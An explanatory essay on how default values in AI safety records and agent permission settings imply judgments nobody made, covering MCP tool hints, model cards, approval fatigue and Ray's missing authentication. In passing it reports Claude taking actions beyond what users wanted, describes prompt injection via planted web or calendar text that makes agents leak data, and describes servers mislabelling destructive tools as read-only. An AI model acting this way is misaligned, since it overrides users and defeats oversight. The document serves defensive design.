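# How default values in AI safety records and settings make claims nobody made

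## How an empty field comes to state something

AI developers publish structured records about the systems they build. People and, increasingly, other programs use these records to learn what a system can do, how its makers tested it and what it may access. Software fills in much of each record. A *default value* is the value that software uses or writes when nobody has supplied one. A *default claim* is a statement that readers take from a record even though no person judged it to be true. Most default values, such as the font of a blank document, are harmless because readers don't treat them as judgments. Default values cause problems in fields where readers do expect a judgment, such as whether a tool deletes data or whether anyone finished the tests.

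Several kinds of record have such fields. A *manifest* is a machine-readable file that declares what a tool, agent or model is and does. Websites can publish manifests too. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) describes agent-permissions.json, a file of rules for visiting AI agents, similar to the robots.txt file that search engines read. A *model card* is a document that developers publish with a model, covering its uses, training data, evaluations, risks and limits.

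An *AI bill of materials* (AIBOM) is a machine-readable inventory of a model's components, data, licence and documentation. It extends the software bill of materials (SBOM). *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its foreign partners, compares an SBOM to a list of ingredients. The G7 countries have agreed minimum requirements for AIBOMs, and *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), a notice from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, describes an AIBOM as a map of an AI system's supply chain. A *permission configuration* is the group of settings that determine what an AI agent may do without asking. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) uses "default stance" to mean what an agent system does before any user has configured it.

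### One manifest, from generator to dashboard

Suppose an engineer starts a new project, an agent that will answer customers' questions about their bills. A command creates a folder of starter files, and among them is this (invented) manifest:

```
network_access: false
evaluations_complete: true
known_limitations: []
approved_by: safety-team
```

The engineer typed none of these values. Whoever wrote the generator declared `network_access` as a yes/no field, which the programming language sets to `false` by default. The generator sets the next line to `true` so that a new project passes the company's validator on its first run, since the validator rejects any other value there. The square brackets are an empty list. `safety-team` came from a sample file that somebody pasted into the generator's template two years earlier.

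That afternoon the engineer gives the agent a web-search tool and does not open the manifest. An automated check confirms that all four fields are present and hold values of the right type. A dashboard then gathers the manifests of every project in the company and colours a field green if it shows no network access, complete evaluations, an empty list of limitations or any approver at all. Two months later, although nobody on the safety team has heard of the project, the head of security looks at its row and concludes that the team evaluated an offline agent, found nothing wrong and signed it off.

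No program in this story malfunctioned. The check tested the form of the file, which a generator can always supply. Something similar happens in real records. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, ran an AIBOM generator on 97,940 models from Hugging Face, the public site where developers share models. The fields that the file format requires were always present, but those for limitations and responsible use were weak or missing.

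The manifest also doesn't keep the billing agent off the internet. *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on software that runs AI agents, treats it as a defect when a manifest field passes validation, appears in the documentation and shows up on every screen but constrains nothing. The paper reports one such field in its own system, a limit on running time, which was discovered after the proofs and evaluation were finished. This defect is separate from a default claim, since an operator may have chosen the time limit carefully. The billing agent's manifest has both problems in the same field, because nobody decided on `false` and nothing enforces it.

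### Four routes to a default claim

A default claim can arise when a program reads a record, a tool creates a file, somebody reuses standard wording, or a reader interprets a gap.

Take reading first. If the billing manifest had no `network_access` line at all, a program with a built-in default would still hand `false` to the dashboard. ToolUniverse, a library of tools for AI agents from the Zitnik lab at Harvard, works like this. Its code looks up two safety hints for each tool, one for whether the tool only reads data and one for whether it is destructive. It uses the tool's own entry if there is one, then a setting for the tool's category, then one for its type. Failing all of those, it returns "read-only" and "not destructive". A comment in the code gives the reason, which is that most of the tools are read-only database queries. As a judgment about a collection that is perfectly sensible.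 The program at the other end, however, receives it as a statement about one particular tool. (The hints belong to the Model Context Protocol, or MCP, a shared interface through which agents call outside tools, and MCP's own defaults are cautious ones.)

A *scaffold*, meaning a starter file or project that a tool generates, can write the default value into the file, as happened with all four lines of the billing manifest. After that, the value looks as if someone typed it. In ToolUniverse, the function that computes the two hints can also store them in the tool's configuration. The next lookup then treats them as the tool author's own choice, which outranks every other source. This happens even to a value that was used only as a last resort, and a later correction to the category setting would not change it.

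People carry over standard wording without reading it. In Hugging Face's automatically generated model card, nearly every entry is the placeholder "More Information Needed", which readers can easily recognise as unfilled. But the "Recommendations" entry says that users "should be made aware of the risks, biases and limitations of the model". This sounds like advice from someone who knows the risks, but it is true of every model and can be included without any analysis. Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template* instead asks for recommendations about the particular model's foreseeable problems. It also lists a "sociotechnic", a person skilled in analysing how technology and society affect each other, as necessary for the parts on bias and risk.

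A reader can also take a blank record as good news. Software teams on GitHub can require automated checks to pass before anyone merges a change into the main code. GitHub's *Status checks* says that a skipped job reports "Success" and does not block the merge, even if the check is required. CircleCI, a company that runs such checks, had planned to do the same but changed its mind. Its *Status Checks for Skipped Jobs in GitHub App Integration* announced that CircleCI would send GitHub no status for a skipped job, so that a required check has to run and pass. People at each company chose how to treat a skipped job, and an engineer who sees a green tick on a change probably doesn't know about that choice.

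### What two-valued storage loses

A yes/no question on a paper form can be ticked yes, ticked no, or left blank, and a blank is easy to see. A program that stores the answer as a single bit can record only yes or no.

Protocol Buffers, or protobuf, a common format for passing structured data between programs, offers both kinds of storage. With "explicit presence" the software keeps the value and a mark that somebody set it, while with "implicit presence" it keeps only the value. Protobuf's *Application Note* lists three possible meanings of a default value under implicit presence: someone set the field to that value, someone cleared it, or nobody ever set it.

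Besides turning a blank into a `false`, software can turn a deliberate `false` into a blank. In the note's worked example, a program that tracks whether fields have been set gives a number the value zero and sends it to a program that does not track this. The second program sends the message straight back. The number is still zero, but the message no longer shows that somebody set it.

A record with *n* yes/no fields that can also be left blank has 3ⁿ possible states, and two-valued storage keeps only 2ⁿ of them. For four fields, that is 16 out of 81. Each of the other 65 states contains at least one blank, and the software stores it as one of the 16. If every field defaults to `false`, each `false` in a stored record was originally either an answer or a blank, so a record with *k* of them could have come from 2ᵏ different originals.

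| Fields that read `false` | Stored records of this kind | Possible originals behind each | Originals in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 24 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 32 |
| 4 | 1 | 16 | 16 |
| All | 16 | | 81 |

When four fields default to `false`, a record with four `true` values shows that all four questions were answered. A record with four `false` values could have come about in sixteen ways, because each value may be an answer or an untouched default, and in only one of those ways did someone answer all four questions. If `false` is also the reassuring answer (no network access, no deletions, no personal data), the record that looks safest provides the least information.

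MCP tools have four such hints. In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) recorded each hint as `true`, `false` or omitted for 98,291 tools on public servers. They found 66 of the 81 possible combinations in use. The second most common was no annotation at all, at 26.0% of tools. If they had stored only two values per field, they could not have counted this group, because its tools would have looked the same as tools that stated the defaults explicitly. Recording omissions still does not show whether a person chose the values that are present. A single publisher supplied 45.0% of the tools, all with every field filled in, and Trofimov and Novikov conclude that the presence of a field is weak evidence of a choice.

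Some record formats are designed to allow for a missing answer. SPDX, a standard for bills of materials, has a field called *useSensitivePersonalInformation* for recording whether a model uses sensitive personal data. The field takes a special type, rather than a plain true or false, that includes an option for making no assertion.

### Why an empty list is worse

`known_limitations: []` is harder to interpret than a doubtful `false`. It can mean that people tested the agent and found no limitations, or that nobody looked. Software often does not distinguish the two. Even the versions of protobuf that record whether a single value was set do not do so for lists, so a list left empty on purpose looks the same as one that was never set.

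Medicine has the same problem with allergy lists, where a wrong guess can harm a patient. HL7 (2023), which publishes a standard for exchanging health records, defines codes for why a list is empty. The code "nilknown" means that a clinician made reasonable enquiries and knows of nothing to enter. By definition, it is a positive statement by a person and "not a default position asserted by a computer system". Other codes mean that nobody asked, that work on the list has not begun, that the information is unobtainable (because the patient is unconscious, for example), that somebody withheld it for privacy or as a matter of policy, or that the list has closed or is no longer relevant.

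Most of these explanations would fit the billing agent. Perhaps the evaluators ran out of time, the legal department removed the list, or the model's supplier would not share its test results. The dashboard treated the empty field as meaning that a proper search had found nothing, which is the least likely explanation for a system built on a language model.

CycloneDX, another standard for bills of materials, has a convention for one version of the problem. Under its *Service Dependencies* documentation, a component that depends on nothing must still appear in the dependency graph, as an empty entry. If a component is missing from the graph, its dependencies may be unknown, and software should not assume it has none. This works only if the tools that write the files follow the convention, and tools are not consistent about blanks. In *Findings on Discrepancy Assessments within the SBOM Ecosystem*,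 the GitHub user dw763j compared 9,970 bills of materials from six generators. Where a package had no version number, some tools wrote an empty string and others wrote `NOASSERTION`, `NONE` or `None`. In the discussion that followed, a contributor to SPDX pointed out that readers cannot infer from an empty or omitted version field why the version is missing.

### Lies, stale statements and honest errors

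The billing agent can reach the internet, but its manifest reads `network_access: false`. The same false line could have come about in other ways. The engineer might have known about the web search and typed `false` to get through review, which would be a lie. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project warns that MCP's hints can be abused in the same way, since a server can declare a tool read-only and have it delete the user's files. Or the engineer might have checked correctly in March and added the search tool in April, in which case the statement is out of date. Or the engineer might have looked carefully but missed a library that contacts an outside server, which would be an honest error. In each case a person made the statement, so it makes sense to ask them when and on what grounds, but a default claim has no such person to ask.

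When no one ever asserted a value, the remedy is for someone to make the judgment for the first time. A penalty for false statements deters liars, and an expiry date catches statements that have gone stale, but neither does much in this case.

A default claim can be true. If the agent had no web search, the manifest would have been right about the network by luck. The text alone doesn't show whether a value is a default or a claim someone made. An engineer who opens the file, checks the agent's tools and leaves the generated `false` unchanged has now made that claim.

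The person who wrote the generator chose `false` as a starting point for projects in general and knew nothing about this agent. A field that names an author does not show that anyone checked a particular value either. The CISA guidance defines the author of a bill of materials as the entity that operates the generating tool, and has a separate field for the tool's name. The author field therefore identifies who ran the generator, which is useful for accountability. A default of `approved_by: safety-team` is worse, because it attributes a decision to real people who never made it.

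### Three views of what a blank should mean

Blanks are common in AI safety records. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports on an index of AI agents in which 64% of safety-related fields were unreported for browser agents, 63% for agents that automate business work, and 43% for chat agents. Any program that reads such records has to handle the blanks somehow, and designers disagree about how.

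One view is that software should assume the worst, treating a tool with no description as dangerous until somebody states otherwise. Another is that defaults should be permissive, so that a system works immediately and its users tighten the settings where they need to. A third is that software should supply no value, and a question nobody answered should stay visibly unanswered or be marked "unknown".

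## The case for assuming the worst when a field is empty

The argument for assuming the worst comes from computer security. In 1975 two computer scientists at MIT, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, published eight design principles for computers that hold information belonging to several people. One of them, which they credited to E. Glaser, is the *fail-safe default*. Nobody has access until someone grants it, so the computer refuses access if nobody has made a decision.

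Their reason was that designers make mistakes under any rule, but people notice only some of them. Suppose a company lists the people who may open its salary file, and an administrator forgets to add the new payroll clerk. The clerk can't open the file and complains, and the administrator corrects the list the same day. Now suppose the company lets everyone open the file except the people on a list, and the administrator forgets to add a contractor. The contractor could read the salaries for years, because no error message appears and nobody has a reason to check.

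Saltzer and Schroeder also expected that in any large system people would think too little about some of the things in it. An empty safety field is often a sign of exactly that. If a program treats an unlabelled tool as dangerous and the tool turns out to be harmless, the user gets an unnecessary question and may complain to the publisher, who can add the label. If the program treats the tool as harmless and it is dangerous, nobody learns of the mistake until the tool deletes something. The cautious rule also gives the publisher a reason to fill in the field, since a blank annoys the publisher's own users. (Whether publishers then fill it in truthfully is another matter.)

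Governments have taken up the idea under the name "secure by default". CISA and partner agencies abroad issued voluntary guidance on it in April 2023 and revised it that October. They ask manufacturers to ship products with the important protections switched on, and to replace the "hardening guide", which explains how to make a product secure, with a "loosening guide", which explains what a customer risks by relaxing the protections.

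The European Union has written this principle into law. The Cyber Resilience Act, in force since December 10, 2024, will require manufacturers to sell products with digital elements in a secure-by-default configuration from December 11, 2027, unless a business customer agrees otherwise for a tailor-made product. Both the guidance and the act cover how a product is set up when the customer receives it, not how a program should read a blank in somebody else's record. For AI tools, that decision has mostly fallen to the people who design the file formats and interfaces.

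### What an undeclared tool means in MCP

The designers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) chose the cautious reading of an empty field. A *server*, the program that offers the tools, may attach four yes/no hints to each tool. A *client*, the program on the agent's side, can use them to decide how carefully to proceed. *Class ToolAnnotations*, MCP's reference page for C# programmers, sets out what a client should assume when the server omits a hint.

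| Hint | What `true` means | Assume if omitted | Sensible precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | `false` | Ask before running it |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool can make destructive changes, and doesn't only add things | `true` | Warn the user |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same input has no further effect | `false` | Don't retry automatically |
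| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with unpredictable outside sources, as a web search does | `true` | Check its output for hostile instructions |

If the billing agent has a tool called `issue_refund` and its publisher declared nothing about it, a client that follows these defaults asks the user before the refund and warns that the tool may do damage. If the connection drops halfway, the client does not resend the request, since that could pay the customer twice. It also treats the tool's reply as text that a stranger might have written. These precautions seem reasonable for refunds, but an undeclared `look_up_balance` gets the same treatment, even though it changes nothing and repeating the call is harmless.

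The cautious value is `false` for two of the hints and `true` for the other two, but much software turns a blank into `false`. A client that stored the four hints as plain yes/no values would correctly treat a tool with blank hints as able to change things and unsafe to repeat. It would also treat the tool as destroying nothing and never touching the outside world. The C# library avoids this by storing each hint in a type with a third value, `null`, for "unspecified". The client then has to apply the cautious value itself.

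Assuming that a tool contacts the outside world is useful even when the tool itself does no damage. The programmer Simon Willison calls it the "lethal trifecta" when an agent can read private data, encounters untrusted content and can send information out. An attacker who plants instructions in a web page or a calendar event may then be able to make the agent leak the data. A client that knows nothing about a tool has to allow that the tool may bring in hostile text, send data out, or both. If the agent can already read the customer's account, the client has good reason to stop and ask before using the tool.

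### The dispute over hints that nobody can trust

The hints entered the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification in March 2025 after an argument, which *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Hungerford, Morrow and Chang, 2026) recounts on the protocol's blog. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, agreed during the review that the information would be very useful if a client could trust it. But he wondered what a client could do with the hints, since a server's hints can be false. Basil Hosmer, another participant, wanted clients to ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the tool's display title.

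As a compromise, the project called all the annotations hints, required clients to treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and let each client decide how much weight to give them. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current specification, keeps that requirement and recommends that a person should always be able to refuse a tool call. The project's list of changes for the July 2026 revision includes none to the hints (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

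Cautious defaults make Hosmer's rule workable. A client that ignores a hint still needs some value to use in its place, and MCP's defaults treat the tool as one that could do damage. With permissive defaults, ignoring an untrusted server's hints would mean treating all its tools as safe, including any that the server had correctly marked as destructive.

A client can also be slightly less strict than Hosmer without trusting anyone. A malicious server has little to gain by declaring its own tool destructive, so the client can believe warnings and disregard only reassurances. This at least partly answers Spahr-Summers's question, although an honest publisher on an unknown server still can't spare its users the prompts. The Model Context Protocol project chartered a group on tool annotations in April 2026, and the charter lists the relation between annotations, trust and human approval among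 the open questions.

None of this protects a user whose client has no approval prompt. For *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026) examined 1,723 applications on GitHub that connect to MCP servers. They used a language model to classify most of the code and checked a sample by hand. Only 37.2% of the applications wait for the user's approval before each tool call. In the other 62.8%, the application's language model can run an enabled tool without further approval.

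Many of those applications do let users choose in advance which servers or tools are active. But 20.0% of all the applications have neither that control nor an approval step. Majeed and colleagues give the example of NextChat, a chat application whose code logs a tool call and sends it on without asking the user. ChatMCP shows a dialog that the user must answer before the tool runs.

Their categories don't cover whether an application reads the hints. But an application with no approval step cannot prompt the user about an undeclared tool, whatever default the specification recommends. The Model Context Protocol post reports that, as of March 2026, even the clients that did ask for approval never showed the hints in their prompts. Most also treated installing a server as proof that the user trusted it. The cautious default is therefore well established in the specification but much less so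 in the programs people run.

### When is it worth asking?

Saltzer and Schroeder explain why a needless refusal is easier to notice than a needless permission. To decide how many needless questions are worth putting up with, we also need to compare the trouble they cause with the harm from needless permissions.

Take a call to an undeclared tool. Let *p* be the probability that the call is destructive, and *L* the loss if a destructive call goes ahead. Let *C* be the loss from interrupting the user over a harmless call, and *r* the share of destructive calls that the user catches when the client asks.

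If the client runs the tool without asking, the expected loss is *pL*. If it asks, the user stops a share *r* of the destructive calls, which reduces the expected loss to (1 − *r*)*pL*. But with probability 1 − *p* the call was harmless and the client interrupted the user for nothing, so asking also has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*. Asking is the cheaper choice when

*rpL* > (1 − *p*)*C*,

or, rearranged to show how attentive the user has to be,

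*r* > (1 − *p*)*C* / (*pL*).

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 3% of calls to undeclared tools are destructive, a destructive call costs 200 dollars, and a needless question costs 50 cents of the user's time. Running every call without asking loses an average of 0.03 × 200 = 6 dollars per call. Asking every time costs an average of 0.97 × 0.50 = 48.5 cents per call in needless questions. Asking therefore saves money if the user catches more than 0.485 / 6, or about 8%, of the destructive calls.

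Even a user who wrongly approves nine out of ten destructive calls meets that threshold. Asking a perfectly attentive user saves about $5.50 per call, and supporters of cautious defaults have roughly this situation in mind.

The share of destructive calls the user has to catch depends heavily on the assumptions. If only 0.3% of the calls are destructive, the user has to catch 83% of them. If those rarer calls also cost 2,000 dollars each, the share falls back to about 8%. So a cautious default makes good sense for an agent with access to a company's production database. It makes much less sense for one working on scratch files, where *L* is close to zero because anyone can restore them.

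The comparison simplifies a good deal. It assumes users never refuse a harmless call, though such refusals would be a further drawback of asking. It also treats *r* as fixed, when in practice it changes as people get tired.

### Do people read the prompts?

Critics of cautious defaults say that constant prompts train people to approve everything, a problem known as *approval fatigue*. Some of the best recent evidence comes from Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, which, in manual mode, asks for approval before running commands. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of prompts. By August 2026, the figure was 97%, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

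A high approval rate doesn't prove much by itself. If 3% of calls are destructive, even a perfect reviewer approves 97% of all calls. To find out whether reviewers refuse the right calls, somebody has to show them calls known to be dangerous.

Anthropic tested whether people catch dangerous commands in permission prompts. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for what they understood to be a coding study, run in an environment set up for the test. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. (Approving it did nothing harmful, since only the text had changed.) The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

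The next table applies these rates to the invented example, in dollars. The last column shows how common destructive calls must be before asking saves money, with *L* and *C* unchanged.

| Point in the session | Share caught (*r*) | Loss avoided per call | Net gain from asking | Asking pays if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 17% | 1.02 | 0.54 | 1.4% |
| All testers | 13.6% | 0.82 | 0.33 | 1.8% |
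| After 50 or more prompts | 5% | 0.30 | −0.19 | 4.8% |

With these numbers, the critics are right about long sessions and wrong about short ones. On average, asking is still worth it, even though the testers missed six of every seven dangerous commands.

The decline also means that each prompt costs more than the interruption. Suppose the catch rate falls in a straight line from 17% to 5% over fifty prompts. Each prompt then lowers the rate for every later one by 0.24 percentage points. At 6 dollars of expected loss per call, that makes each later prompt worth about 1.4 cents less. Over fifty later prompts this adds up to 72 cents, more than the 50 cents we counted for the interruption. A client that asks about every undeclared balance lookup leaves the user less attentive when it asks about the refund.

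I would not put much weight on the exact catch rates. Anthropic published them to explain why it was replacing manual approval with its own product. The testers were not protecting their own files, which may have made them careless. But the planted commands were obviously dangerous, and people presumably miss more of the subtle ones.

Users' settings are further evidence of this. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt. For many of them the rule covered any program in a language such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed altogether. For these users the cautious default has produced an *r* of zero, since the client no longer shows them prompts.

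Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission prompts. Plans come up less often and give the user something to think about. This suggests that a cautious default works best when it leads to few questions, each about something that matters.

Saltzer and Schroeder anticipated this problem. Their eight principles also include "psychological acceptability", which means that an interface should be so easy to use that people routinely apply the protections correctly. A prompt that people approve out of habit violates this principle, even though it follows the fail-safe principle.

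### Caution without a prompt

A client can be cautious about an undeclared tool without asking a person every time. If trusted servers provide accurate hints, the client can run the read-only tools and ask only about the rest. Having software do the first review also reduces the number of prompts.

Claude Code's auto mode uses a fail-safe default: it checks tools that nobody has listed as safe. According to Anthropic, a fixed list of tools that cannot change anything can run without this check, as can edits to files inside the project. Users can add narrow rules of their own. Shell commands, outside tools and everything else go to a *classifier*, here a language model that decides whether to block the action. The classifier also judges the particular call, so a blank label matters less.

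In Anthropic's comparison, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers had seen, far above the 8% bar, without interrupting the user each time. Anthropic found that an earlier version of the classifier did less well on real mistakes, missing 17% of 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what a user wanted.

It reached that figure by balancing caution against convenience. The classifier's first stage, told to err towards blocking, missed 6.6% of the 52 actions but also flagged 8.5% of ordinary calls. A slower second check cut the false alarms to 0.4% but let more of the dangerous actions through. Anthropic says that auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, but the testers' behaviour suggests that careful review is rare.

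### A cautious default is also a claim nobody made

Suppose a client warns that a currency converter "may delete data" because its publisher left the hints blank. Nobody judged the converter to be destructive. The warning is false for this tool, and it comes from a default, just as a "read-only" label would have.

People who favour caution can accept this and point to the costs. In the invented example, a false warning costs 50 cents and a false reassurance costs 200 dollars. False warnings are much more common because most tools are harmless, but the needless questions they cause cost an average of 48.5 cents per call, compared with 6 dollars for the damage from false reassurances. A false warning is also easy to notice because it appears on the user's screen.

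Assuming the worst works well for the user's next decision but less well for keeping records. If every blank produces the same warning as a declared danger, a user can't tell a publisher who knows that a tool deletes files from one who never thought about it. The problem gets worse if a client writes `destructiveHint: true` into a stored record, because later readers will take it for the publisher's own statement. MCP's design doesn't require this, since the client can make the assumption when it needs to act and leave the field empty.

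A more serious difficulty is that refusing access is sometimes the worse mistake. Massacci argues in *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle* that Saltzer and Schroeder assumed people use computers to get at information. If a system refuses someone a file, that person is no worse off than before. But when software controls a physical object, refusing access can leave the object in a dangerous state with nobody able to intervene.

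Massacci's main example is the Ethiopian Airlines crash of March 2019. The pilots tried to override the anti-stall software, which was acting on faulty sensor readings, but the software kept control and pushed the aircraft into a dive. In access-control terms, the pilots asked for permission and did not get it. Massacci also describes an attack that disconnected the heating controllers of some Finnish apartment blocks from the internet. The controllers kept rebooting to restore the connection, and the heating went off. Restarting it took manual intervention, and Massacci asks what would have happened if the software had blocked that.

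An agent's tools can raise the same problem on a smaller scale. For example, an undeclared tool called `stop_job` might shut down a program that is running up a large bill. If the client asks for approval at three in the morning and nobody answers until eight, the program keeps running for those five hours.

The cost comparison can include this by replacing *C* with *C* + *D*, where *D* is the cost of waiting for an answer when the call is harmless. With the earlier numbers, asking stops being worthwhile once *D* goes above about 5.70 dollars, even for a user who catches every destructive call. None of MCP's four hints lets a publisher say that delay would do harm, so a client can't make this calculation from the hints alone. Someone who knows what the tool is for has to decide which mistake would be worse. Massacci found the same gap in a US government catalogue of security measures for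 control systems, which tells organisations to choose between failing open and failing closed but doesn't explain how.

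## The case for permissive defaults that users tighten

A company that ships a tool often doesn't know what its customers will use it for, so it can't tell whether a default that is too strict would be worse than one that is too loose. The same program may run on a student's laptop, on a university cluster with no outside connection and in a bank. Strict access checks make sense in the bank but waste the student's time. Supporters of permissive defaults conclude that the company should ship settings that work everywhere and let the operator tighten them, since the operator knows the network, the data and the users.

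Upgrades strengthen the case for permissive defaults, because a new default also reaches systems that are already running. Suppose the company with the billing agent installs a routine update whose new default blocks any reply containing an account number. Customers stop getting those replies, and the company may then put off later updates, including the ones that fix security holes.

Users also remove protection that gets in their way, like the Claude Code users who bypassed permission checks altogether. A mild filter that people leave on may protect them better than a strict one they switch off.

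A supplier can favor permissive defaults and still be candid about the risks. It can state in its documentation which protections are missing and that the operator is responsible for adding them. It can also warn against relying on a weak protection, which might do more harm than none if it stops people from building a proper one.

### Upgrades that don't start blocking

Cisco's DefenseClaw is a security program for AI agents that scans the add-ons users install and checks prompts and model responses while the agent runs. Cisco's *Defaults* describes three ready-made profiles and explains that the company would rather customers opt into stricter behaviour than have an upgrade "silently start blocking your traffic".

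| | Permissive | Default | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill (a kind of add-on) with a critical finding | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Skill with a high-severity finding | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| Skill with a medium-severity finding | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
| Severity at which it blocks prompts and responses | Critical | Critical | Medium |
| Severity at which it raises an alert | High | Medium | Low |
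| Verdicts from Cisco AI Defense | Advisory | Full trust | Full trust |
| Asks a person to approve | No | No | Yes, from high severity |

"Advisory" means DefenseClaw shows the verdicts of Cisco AI Defense, another Cisco product, but never blocks anything because of them. Cisco recommends the permissive profile for the first week of any rollout, so customers can see in the log what stricter settings would have done. This is probably the best way to use a permissive default, because customers learn during the week what Cisco didn't know about their deployment. It works only if somebody reads the log and then changes the profile.

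As a compromise, the middle profile blocks the worst add-ons from the first day but lets a prompt with a high-severity finding through with an alert.

Some of these settings are easy to misread. Cisco says nothing is blocked in the first week, but its own table shows that even the permissive profile blocks critical findings. The installer also writes a configuration file that turns human approval off and, on the next line, sets the approval threshold to `HIGH`. Cisco warns that DefenseClaw therefore never requests human approval, but an auditor who searched the file for the threshold could easily think it does.

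If one of the program's checks returns a malformed response, the program lets the agent continue by default. Cisco calls this "conservative" because a faulty check shouldn't stop the agent, though a security engineer would normally use that word for stopping it. Cisco's default is probably right for an agent that drafts newsletters but not for one that issues refunds, which illustrates the supporters' point about unknown settings.

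### Why Google leaves its adjustable filters off

Developers who build on Google's Gemini models can set filters for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material, dangerous content and attempts to get round the filters. According to Google's *Safety settings*, any filter the developer doesn't set is "Off" by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models. Google's reason is the model's "inherent safety". It considers the model's ordinary behaviour sufficient for most uses, and advises developers to change the settings only if an application consistently needs it.

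The filters' earlier default blocked anything with a medium or high probability of being unsafe, and Google said that default, too, was designed to work for most use cases. Better-trained models could justify the change, but Google gives no figures with its reason. In *Understand and configure safety settings*, its guide for app developers, Google acknowledges that the models can still produce harmful responses, especially when somebody explicitly asks for them.

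Even when every adjustable filter is off, Google blocks certain severe harms, such as content that endangers children, and developers can't disable this. A reviewer who sees that the adjustable filters are off might therefore be too alarmed, while one who sees no filter settings in the code might wrongly assume that some standard filtering applies.

The case against strict filters is fairly strong here. A developer writing dialogue for a violent video game has good reason to allow material that would be out of place in a homework helper, and Google can't tell from the request alone which of the two sent it. Translation tools also need lenient filters, because a translator can't leave out the threats in a crime film. pyVideoTrans' *Gemini Safety Filtering* explains that the video translation tool applies the most lenient setting and that users may still see translations blocked.

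The filters also block content based on how likely it is to be unsafe, not how severe it is. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" may get a higher probability than "The robot slashed me up", although many people would find the second worse. A strict threshold can therefore block a good deal of mild material before it blocks the worst.

Permissive defaults can still cause problems when a developer upgrades. A developer who relied on the earlier default and then moved to Gemini 2.5 would lose the adjustable filters without touching the safety settings. No error message would reveal the change, just as none would reveal the needless permissions that worried Saltzer and Schroeder.

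### Ray and the trusted network

Ray is an open-source framework, developed by Anyscale, that runs users' AI code across a group of machines called a cluster. For years Ray had no built-in authentication, so anyone who could reach a cluster over the network could run code on it.

In an advisory, the security firm Bishop Fox (2023) listed Ray's missing authentication as a vulnerability. Anyscale disagreed in *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023), arguing that it was not even a bug, because Ray's purpose is to run the code people send it. It said the security boundary lies outside the cluster, and operators must keep untrusted machines, including those on the public internet, beyond that boundary. Anyscale had considered adding authentication but feared that users would place too much trust in something that provided only "the facade of security". It accepted that reasonable people could differ and promised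 to add authentication in a later release.

The US National Vulnerability Database labels the entry "Disputed", and its *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* (2023) gives Anyscale's position beside the description of the problem. OSV, a database for open-source software, still marked the entry as disputed in October 2026, with a severity of 9.8 out of 10 (*CVE-2023-48022*, 2023).

Attackers meanwhile used the open clusters. In *ShadowRay 2.0*, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) describe two campaigns that their company, Oligo Security, investigated. In the first, which Oligo made public in March 2024, attackers took over thousands of servers to mine cryptocurrency and steal data and credentials. In November 2025, Oligo reported that new attackers were doing much the same with software that spread by itself between exposed clusters.

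Oligo, which sells protection for such systems, said more than 230,000 Ray servers were exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of its first report. Some were decoys, and Oligo had confirmed only a portion as vulnerable or compromised.

Anyscale's advice was sound, and Bishop Fox also told users to keep their clusters on isolated networks. But an operator who started Ray got a working cluster with no password, and could reasonably assume it was safe to run that way. That impression was a default claim. It contradicted Anyscale's documentation, which nobody had to read to start a cluster. Lumelsky and Elbaz found that users often deployed Ray without heeding the warning. The documentation made clear who was responsible for an open cluster, but evidently too few operators closed theirs.

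A separate flaw cast doubt on relying on a trusted network. In August 2026 CISA added it to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. Saglam (2026), writing for Anyscale in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, explains that a malicious web page could run commands on a developer's computer through a copy of Ray running there. This could happen even though the developer had exposed nothing to the internet, because the browser was inside the network boundary and brought in code from outside. Ray 2.52.0 had fixed the flaw in November 2025, so only people on older versions were at risk.

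The same release brought the promised authentication, which requires a secret token from anyone who connects. Saglam (2025), in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, wrote that it would ship "as an opt-out", but it stayed off unless the operator enabled it. VulnCheck lists that default as a vulnerability in its own right, with a severity of 9.3, in *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration*. By August 2026, Saglam was calling the feature opt-in and saying Anyscale was working to make it the default.

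Ray has since partly made the change. According to its documentation from mid-November 2026, authentication is on by default for many local clusters from version 2.59. Version 2.61 extends this default to every cluster, according to development documentation from later that month.

| Ray version | Operator configures nothing and starts a local cluster from a Python script | Operator configures nothing and starts a cluster from the command line |
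|---|---|---|
| Before 2.52.0 | No authentication exists | No authentication exists |
| From 2.52.0 | Off | Off |
| From 2.59 | On, and Ray creates the token | Off, with a warning, unless a token already exists |
| From 2.61 | On, and Ray creates the token | Ray refuses to start until someone creates a token |

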